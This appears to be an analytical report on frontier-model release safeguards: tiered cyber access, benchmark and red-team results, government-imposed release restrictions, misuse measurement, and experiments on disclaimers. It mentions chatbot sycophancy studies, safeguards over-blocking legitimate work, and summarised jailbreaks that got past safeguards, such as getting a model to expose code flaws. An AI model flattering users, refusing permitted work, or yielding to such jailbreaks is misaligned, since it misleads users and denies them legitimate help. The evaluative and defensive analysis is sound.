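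These checks make it harder to apply under a false name and give Anthropic someone to hold responsible, but they do not establish what an approved person intends to do. Applicants also attest to their own security measures, such as background checks on staff, and an attestation is weaker evidence than an inspection. The limits on user numbers should help prevent a repeat of the Mythos Preview incident, in which outsiders got in through a contractor, but Defense Access has no such limit by default.

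AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, published an account by a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, under the earlier version of the programme. Quick approval makes tiered access tolerable for small teams, but it also leaves less time to notice a false application.

Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and physical damage. By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to use its access for clients. The firm can get this permission for a service in which its staff operate the model and clients receive finished work, but not yet for a product that lets customers prompt the model themselves.

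Members must also let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. For Mythos-class models the usual period is 30 days, and Anthropic has promised not to train new models on the data. Retention matters because each request in an attack can look harmless unless it is read with the others. But organisations with an existing exemption may use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and leaves any human review to the customer by default. This would protect trade secrets, but it would be less effective against misuse by the customer's senior staff.

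### How well the tiers held in tests

Anthropic used CyScenarioBench to test whether the safeguards enforce the boundaries between tiers. Todd reports that the generally available model's safeguards blocked the attack at the first prompt every time. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 trials. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50 trials, the same success rate as without safeguards.

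This is a good result for the public model and Defense Access. The blocks came where the rules required them, and 46 blocks in 50 trials are unlikely to be due to chance. With only 50 trials, though, the true rate of blocking under Defense Access could plausibly be between about 81% and 98%. Todd does not say how the four unblocked trials ended. If the model succeeded in those as often as it did with Red Team Access, it would have completed about three of the 50.

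Members of Red Team Access are supposed to be able to carry out such operations, so the absence of blocks in this tier means that the programme gives them what it promised. It also means that, for attacks like these, the classifiers offer no protection against a dishonest member. Anthropic still blocks some acts in real time, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise it relies on choosing members well and noticing misuse afterwards, neither of which the benchmark tests. To test the vetting, Anthropic could hire people to apply with false credentials and publish how many it approved.

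Vetting matters more because the model does not reliably identify who has permission. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

A benchmark is also a poor measure of how well the public safeguards withstand deliberate attacks, so Anthropic hired outsiders to try to defeat them. They mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers in a bounty programme for Fable 5 found none in more than 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported results from three organisations.

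| Tester | What it did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, aimed at exploits for publicly documented flaws | No complete exploit from Fable alone; four with a second model's help |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 manual and automated prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker with 24 flawed code files and 200 risky questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two dual-use questions |

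The four exploits at Trajectory Labs are the hardest to interpret. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable. The same testers could check this by attempting the same tasks with only the weaker model. Any difference in success or in hours spent would measure Fable's contribution.

Anthropic made that kind of comparison in June, after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding led to the model's temporary withdrawal. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The safeguards had not worked as intended, but attackers could have got the same help from other models. A count of successful jailbreaks would not show whether each one gave attackers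 anything new. Anthropic has since proposed rating each jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it.

Anthropic commissioned or ran most of these tests and chose how to report them. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. There is good evidence that casual attempts to misuse Fable for hacking usually fail, but weaker evidence that a patient, well-funded group would fail, since it can spend far more than 74 hours trying.

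### What the safeguards cost honest users

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. A wider margin catches more disguised attacks, and a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 wider than in any earlier launch, and it has moved the boundary several times since.

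| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with very broad blocks | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average |
| 1 July | A new classifier blocks the technique Amazon found | More harmless requests flagged in routine coding and debugging |
| Early August | A narrower classifier for biology | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model on biology |
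| 1 September | Fable 5.1 may search source code for flaws | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |

The figure of under 5% makes the disruption look small because it is an average over all users. Suppose 4% of all sessions concerned security or biology and the classifiers blocked every one of them. That would be within Anthropic's figure, yet Fable would be useless to specialists in those fields. This was nearly the case for biology at launch, when Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries.

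Security workers had similar complaints. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 redirected his routine work on incident response, threat detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. These were one expert's early tests, but Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were stricter than ideal.

The 5% figure also does not measure how many of the blocks were mistakes. When misuse is rare, most of what the classifiers flag can be innocent, as with OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers blocked 5% of all sessions, including every malicious one, only one blocked session in 500 would be malicious. The true share of malicious sessions is unknown, and many of the other 499 might involve work that Anthropic intends to restrict.

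The later improvements are real, but part of the 60% drop came from a change in the rules, since Fable 5.1 allows a kind of work that Fable 5 blocked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the drop in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer interventions per session, which are different measures. The 85% reduction for biology mostly helps people with medical or educational questions. Fable still redirects professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research.

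Researchers in those fields can apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. It relaxes only the biology safeguards on Mythos, so a biologist does not also gain help with hacking. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September.

The safeguards can burden users even when the classifiers are right. Anthropic charges for certain blocked requests, including those about biology, even if the model produced no output. It says charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in the categories it charges for. Vetted users face burdens too. In November, Anthropic warned applicants that decisions on Red Team Access were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, and that users in every tier might still have some permitted work blocked.

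Anthropic could make the trade-off much clearer by running CyScenarioBench alongside an equal number of legitimate tasks for each tier. A classifier that blocks 46 of 50 attacks and 2 of 50 legitimate tasks is far better than one that blocks 46 of each, but both would get the same score on the attacks alone.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI took a similar approach at about the same time. On 30 April it restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to verified defenders under its existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to a TechCrunch headline quoted by AppSec Santa, OpenAI had just criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos. OpenAI also restricts access to a biology model, GPT-Rosalind.

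By November, OpenAI had a successor called GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's comparison gives it 61% on CyScenarioBench, against 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic notes that each company's score comes from a different set of tasks. The scores therefore can't show which model is better at attacks or which company's access controls are stronger. Comparing the controls would require running the same tasks at each level of access at both companies.

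According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), another consequence is that security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore help decide which defenders get the best tools. In September, for example, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government.

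Anthropic has since answered part of RUSI's criticism by publishing its criteria and letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days. However, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, so a defender who builds a service around Mythos depends on Anthropic's judgement.

### What misuse reports can show

After release, developers look for misuse in their own records. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts at distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. The operators often use thousands of fake accounts. Distillation particularly threatens tiered access because a company that copies part of Fable's ability can release it without the safeguards. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers to detect distillation of Fable, and in September it added technical restrictions to make distillation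 harder.

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports on misuse they have detected and accounts they have banned. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse happens. They can also help test tiered access if they include the model and the level of access. Misuse through ordinary Fable would mean that the public classifiers had missed something. An attack by an approved member of Red Team Access would suggest a failure in vetting, and one using a member's stolen login would suggest a failure in that member's security.

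The number of banned accounts is much less informative. It depends on how many people misuse the model, how many accounts each opens and what share of those accounts the developer detects. The invented figures below show three ways the number could double.

| | Misusers | Accounts each | Share detected | Accounts banned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 500 | 1 | 40% | 200 |
| Second year, more misuse | 1,000 | 1 | 40% | 400 |
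| Second year, better detection | 500 | 1 | 80% | 400 |
| Second year, more fake accounts | 500 | 2 | 40% | 400 |

An outsider who sees only the last column cannot tell whether things improved, worsened or stayed the same. This is a practical problem because one distillation operation can lead to thousands of bans, while a single account might carry out a far more dangerous attack.

Even an exact count of misusers would not show how much harm the bans prevented. Developers usually ban an account after someone has misused it, perhaps after an attack has succeeded, and that person may then open another account or turn to an open-weight model. But strict verification may deter other people from trying at all, and no count includes them. The number of blocked requests does not show how much harm was prevented either, because many come from honest users and the rest may come from a few people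 trying repeatedly.

Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss. Suppose monitoring catches 80 accounts, and victims and police independently report 20, of which 10 are among the 80. Monitoring has caught half of the accounts that others found. If it does equally well on the rest, there were about 160 accounts in total, and it missed about 80. The estimate will be too low if victims mostly report obvious attacks, which monitoring also finds most easily. A developer could check for this by having its own testers imitate subtle misuse from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many of those accounts the monitoring team finds.

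Anthropic's September update offers one way to measure whether restricting access prevents misuse. From 1 September, any Fable user could search source code for flaws, but searching compiled programs remained blocked. If attacks on previously unknown flaws then rose faster for open-source software than for software available only in compiled form, the old restriction had probably prevented some attacks. The comparison would be rough, because other models improved during the same months and defenders gained the ability on the same day as attackers.

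## Releases staged or halted by the US government in 2026

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves who could use a new model and when. That month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its launch. In both cases, officials were worried about the models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software, the same ability that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April.

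### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the version he signed on 2 June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30.

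The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to prepare classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Using these tests, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

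1. ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The order's wording places the 30 days before even the trusted partners have the model. Press reports, such as the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), instead place them before public release. The difference affects defenders' head start, because software companies can't use the model to repair their code while only the government has it. Defenders lose no time if the 30 days overlap with the developer's own testing, but if the developer adds them to its schedule, defenders start up to a month later while rival models catch up.

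The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The legal publication Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without relying on an existing statute or getting a new law from Congress.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received the directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. American customers could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone to be sure of complying, probably because it had no quick way to check its users' citizenship.

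According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company believed this was the technique Amazon's researchers had found, essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. It also argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

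Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and told reporters that he found no risks beyond those other public models already posed. His finding supports Anthropic's account. The government has not published its own technical case, so outsiders can't check whether it knew of a more serious risk.

The Commerce Department restored access in stages. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, on 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to roughly 100 chosen companies and agencies. The government then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

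The withdrawal stopped people from using Amazon's technique on Fable for those 19 days, but Anthropic could have kept the model online while adding the classifier that now blocks the technique.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. An unnamed source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic.

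On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of the three GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna in descending order of capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch that day. The request therefore replaced a general release with a 13-day preview.

OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 organisations that could use the models at first. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback on them. Roytburg and Nolan and the Associated Press both wrote that the government had to approve customers. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.

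OpenAI wrote in that announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it wanted to learn whether the safeguards limited misuse and whether legitimate users could still work efficiently. Twenty trusted customers can help a great deal with the second question but, as in any preview for chosen users, little with the first. To test the safeguards against misuse, OpenAI relied mainly on automated attacks and outside testers.

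OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the models to the public two days later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run further tests, and OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' source said the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and decided the timing of releases themselves.

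### What changed between preview and release

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) at the start of the preview and an updated version, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), at general release. Comparing the two cards is the best public way to look for effects of the delay.

| | Preview card, 26 June | Release card, 9 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risky biology conversations caught by the monitor in tests | 94.8% | 94.8% |
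| Risky cyber conversations caught by the monitor in tests | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Success rate of OpenAI's best universal jailbreak after fixes | 0% | 0% |
| Strictness of Sol's cyber safeguards | No comparison | Block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' |
| Outside attempts to defeat the safeguards | Mentioned without detailed results | Four private firms and Britain's AI Security Institute |

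The first three rows show little or no change. OpenAI had already reduced the success rate of its best jailbreak from 10% to zero by the time the preview began, so the delay did not cause that drop. The scores for the model's trained refusals of biology requests are identical to three decimal places in both cards, so either the model itself stayed the same or OpenAI did not rerun the test.

The stricter blocking of cyber requests may be a real change. OpenAI presented it in July as a more conservative approach, but did not say whether it introduced the stricter settings during the preview or had used them from the start. To reduce the effect on legitimate users, it let them retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

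The outside tests are the most informative addition. The four private firms began on 3 June and worked for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before general release. Any fault they found after 26 June would have reached the public under the original plan. The release card doesn't date the findings, so readers can't tell whether any were made after that date.

The British institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix each one the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. GPT-5.6 therefore went on general release with safeguards that skilled testers had repeatedly defeated, less than a month after the Commerce Department had halted Fable 5 over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak.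 There could be good reasons for treating the two models differently; CAISI may, for example, have judged Fable more dangerous once someone got past its safeguards. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied the same standard to both companies.

In the release card's chapter on safeguards, OpenAI credits outside testers with specific improvements but attributes none to preview customers. The chapter also doesn't report how often the safeguards wrongly blocked those customers, which the preview was well suited to measure. To show what the 13 days achieved, OpenAI could still test the June and July safeguards on the same attacks and legitimate tasks. Any improvement would be an upper limit on the preview's benefit, because OpenAI would also have kept working on the safeguards after an open launch.

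### A precaution or a licence

The government argues that some models can now hack well enough to threaten national security, and that officials should know whether the models' safeguards work before everyone gets access. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington about Mythos but conceded there was "some truth" in the concern.

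OpenAI accepted the preview as the quickest route to general release. It objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, foreign partners and the people defending computer systems. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. This reason had evidently not led it to plan a preview before the government asked for one.

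Several outside experts consider the arrangement licensing in practice. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was repurposing existing powers into a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it informal licensing without consistent rules. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's consent was hardly free, since it came two weeks after the government had forced models from its competitor Anthropic off the market. The think tank opposes the president politically, and much of its article is about how a president could abuse this power. But the article accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and recommends that Congress consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and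 court review.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, likewise considers security review before release reasonable in principle, because governments have reviewed other dual-use technologies for decades, but objects to the secrecy. Export rules for encryption, for instance, stated publicly which key lengths they covered, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants similar public thresholds for AI, a deadline after which the developer may release the model by default, written reasons for each decision, and a right of appeal. RUSI similarly compares the US with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published legal powers.

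These critics have a strong case about how the process works. A developer can decline a voluntary request, but after what happened to Anthropic, declining would be a serious commercial risk. Limiting GPT-5.6 may still have been a sensible precaution, because a review can catch a dangerous fault even if its rules are unpublished.

### The framework since August

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it excludes open models. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear even which models it covers. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer affects safety testing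 because a British government body found the most serious reported weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards.

It is also unclear who now chooses the early users. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find and fix software flaws together. A CNBC report, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), quoted unnamed sources who expected the White House to approve the partners for future early releases. A White House official again said such decisions belonged to the companies.

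Anthropic kept its own tiers for versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos. The government's influence was most visible in the restricted tiers, where it held talks with Anthropic about wider access to Mythos 5.1 and took part in reviewing applications for Specialized Access. OpenAI also still treats its security model separately, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6 Cyber alongside those for its general models. Because the framework is secret, outsiders have no published terms to compare any of these releases with.

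### How much harm the restrictions prevented

A government can impose a release stage faster than most developers would, and for reasons a developer might prefer to ignore. The effect on customers depends heavily on timing. The preview made customers wait two weeks for something they had never had, whereas the withdrawal disrupted people who already relied on the models. De Mooy notes that universities, health systems and banks now know that the government can switch off an important supplier without warning.

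Two weeks is also a short head start for defenders. In the earlier example of 1,000 software flaws, defenders who fix 5% of the remaining flaws a month would fix about 22 in 13 days, and at 20% a month they would fix about 92. Those figures assume that defenders have the model, which only about 20 organisations did at first. On 17 July, eight days after GPT-5.6's general release, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks responded that America would lose the AI race if it bogged itself down in rules that other countries ignored. Before Kimi K3 appeared, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese ones.

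The restrictions may still have prevented harm. A brief delay could be very valuable if testers used it to find and close an easy route to serious attacks. To judge whether the restrictions helped, outsiders would need to know what the models could do for an attacker that public models could not, how the safeguards failed, and which faults the companies fixed before access widened. CAISI could publish much of this in summary without describing any usable attack. But De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

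De Mooy proposes publishing yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. These would reveal delays and unequal treatment, but not harm avoided. They would record GPT-5.6 as a model that the government reviewed and OpenAI released about two weeks late, whether CAISI had found a dangerous fault that OpenAI then repaired or had found nothing.

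## Experiments on warnings meant to prevent mistakes

Staged access and safeguard classifiers limit what people can get from a model, while disclaimers leave its answers unchanged and are meant to influence what people do with them. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, give the example of a lawyer whose legal brief included court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. A disclaimer is supposed to prompt the kind of check the lawyer could have made by looking up the opinions.

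### What users see

The most familiar disclaimer is the line that stays on the screen in ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" (quoted in Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*). A 2023 version warned more specifically of inaccurate information about people, places or facts. Models also include cautions in some medical and legal answers but not others.

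Two US states also require reminders from companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or therapist. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The reminder must appear at the start of an interaction, though it need not appear there more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Carpenter Wellington's *New State AI Companion Chatbot Laws Impose Safety Standards* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day.

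California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose this, and must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that cautious companies may want to tell every user.

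### Trust, detection and decisions

Researchers have measured how much people trust a model, whether they notice that a particular answer is wrong, and what they decide to do. These outcomes do not always change together.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) measured how well people detect fabrications in AI answers. They showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. Half the participants saw a general warning modelled on ChatGPT's 2023 notice with every answer, and the others saw no warning.

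The warning raised the share of subtle falsehoods that people recognised from 25.3% to 31.8%, and of obvious ones from 48.4% to 57.4%. It did not make people doubt the true answers, which both groups rated at about 4 out of 5 for accuracy. Participants who saw the warning caught about one more of the 12 falsehoods on average, but still missed more than half. The warning also made people click "dislike" more often, but had no significant effect on how often they liked or shared answers, including false ones.

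This experiment is the best evidence here that a general disclaimer can help people tell true answers from false ones. But two thirds of the answers participants saw were false, and they knew they had to judge accuracy, whereas in ordinary use most answers are right and nobody asks users to rate them.

Kıyak and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT's current notice affects users' decisions. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

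The paper's title overstates this result. The students paid little attention to the advice even without the notice, so there was little overreliance to reduce. The notice could also have more than halved the odds of students changing their diagnosis, or more than doubled them. Because the researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, changing a diagnosis was not clearly a mistake. The trial gives no reason to think that the notice works, but it did not test whether the notice helps people reject wrong advice.

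*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two logic questions from the US law school entrance test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. One group saw the advice alone. A second saw it followed by a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context. A third saw it with red highlighting on the words the model was least certain of, and a fourth got an argument that hinted at the answer without stating it.

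The first two columns below give Bo and colleagues' results for cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The last two are a worked example showing how many times in 100 such disagreements people would correctly decide whether to follow the advice, if the advice were right in 50 of them or in 90.

| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Good choices if 50 are right | Good choices if 90 are right |
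| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 55.0 | 63.8 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57.0 | 53.0 |
| Answer only hinted at | 58% | 63% | 60.5 | 58.5 |

Highlighting made people more sceptical of all the advice. This helps slightly if the advice is wrong half the time, but if it is usually right, people do worse than with no warning. Reporting only the rise from 44% to 62% would have made highlighting look like a clear success.

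The plain disclaimer was the only one of the three that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice. This result is encouraging but tentative, because the disclaimer's effect on following right advice could easily be chance, and participants who saw it did not give significantly more correct answers. In a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar, the disclaimer did not improve the balance. It made people less likely to adopt bad estimates outright (they resisted 79% of the time, up from 68%), but they also seemed to adopt fewer good ones.

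### Doubt about a particular answer

A standing notice is the same for every answer, but a warning can instead be part of an individual answer, as an expression of doubt. Kim and colleagues tested this with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For two of these groups, half the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", or impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but".

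| | No AI | AI without doubt | Impersonal doubt | First-person doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence in the AI's answers, out of 5 | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |

First-person doubt significantly changed all three measures, including the most important, correct answers. Impersonal doubt had effects in the same direction, but they could have been due to chance. People without the AI still did best, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. The benefit of doubt was therefore mostly that it reduced the mistakes caused by the AI's answers.

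Kim and colleagues also compared answers with and without doubt within the same group. When the AI was wrong, first-person doubt raised the share of correct final answers from 43.6% to 52.0%. When the AI was right, doubt lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those figures are accurate, expressing doubt about an answer improves accuracy overall only when the answer has at least a 26% chance of being wrong, since 3.0 × 0.74 roughly equals 8.4 × 0.26. For impersonal doubt, which lowered accuracy more when the AI was right, the threshold is about 44%. A model that is right 90% of the time would therefore make its users slightly less accurate if it expressed doubt about every answer.

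These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis with large margins of error. But they show why a model should express doubt selectively. The experiment added phrases expressing doubt to answers at random. A model that could identify its likely errors would do better with the same phrases.

The phrase that introduces an answer can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on answers 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Expressions of doubt had a much smaller effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because participants could look up the question and then agree with the AI.

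### Wording, placement and repetition

Specific warnings have changed people's opinions of a chatbot more reliably than general ones, but they have not always changed people's decisions. The largest experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), concerned sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. They saw one of three warnings in a banner above the chat, or no banner.

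The simplest banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A second warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Both slightly lowered trust in the chatbot and the wish to use it again, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Neither significantly changed how right people thought they were, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends.

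Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be worthwhile. Their results do not rule out an effect of that size on people's belief that they were in the right, since the plausible range extends to about 0.20. Every participant got the flattering chatbot, so the evidence that flattery influences people comes from earlier studies. Still, the warnings changed trust more clearly than behaviour, in a sample large enough to detect fairly small changes.

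The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar split. In one study it covers, teaching people to be wary of AI as a source lowered their general trust, but false AI-written content influenced their reasoning as much as before. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who then received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse about diagnoses than those who received correct ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but if such a gap remained after 20 hours of teaching, a one-line notice is unlikely to close it.

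*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that warning people that a chatbot was intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. The experiment divided 1,500 people into three groups of about 500. Before the chat, one group saw this warning, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and the third saw neither. People may find flattery harder to discount than an argument because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, it concerns their view of themselves.

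The same experiment helps explain why the label "This chatbot is AI" has so little effect. Of the people who saw no label, 98% already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. A warning gives people no reason to act differently if they already know what is in it. But few users are likely to know which of a model's answers are wrong, or that a company has set the model up to persuade them.

There is much less evidence about placement. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, in bold at the end, in ordinary type at the end, or nowhere. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. However, people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.40 for the bold version, so the question evidently does not measure influence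 well. Similarly, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, 29.5% of the group without a label reported having seen one. Observing what people do would be a better test of whether a notice works than asking them about it.

Todkar also found that some people took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One said it made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. A disclaimer could increase overreliance in this way, but a few comments are not enough to tell how common this reaction is.

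The experiments vary too much to compare the timing of their warnings. Kim and colleagues put an expression of doubt at the start of an answer, Bo and colleagues put a reminder at the end, and Ibrahim and colleagues kept a banner in view throughout. Bo and colleagues also made people answer each question before seeing any advice, which by itself encourages independent thought. People who go straight to the chatbot may rely on it more and respond differently to the same disclaimer.

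The most important gap is probably that these experiments did not test repeated exposure over a long period. Participants typically spent about 10 minutes on Bo and colleagues' experiment, 16 on Nahar and colleagues' and 20 on Kim and colleagues', whereas a regular user of ChatGPT sees its notice every day for years. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary. They suggest that static disclaimers may suit new or occasional users best, and that services might show them only where errors are common. Any benefit in these short experiments may therefore be close to the most that a permanent notice could achieve.

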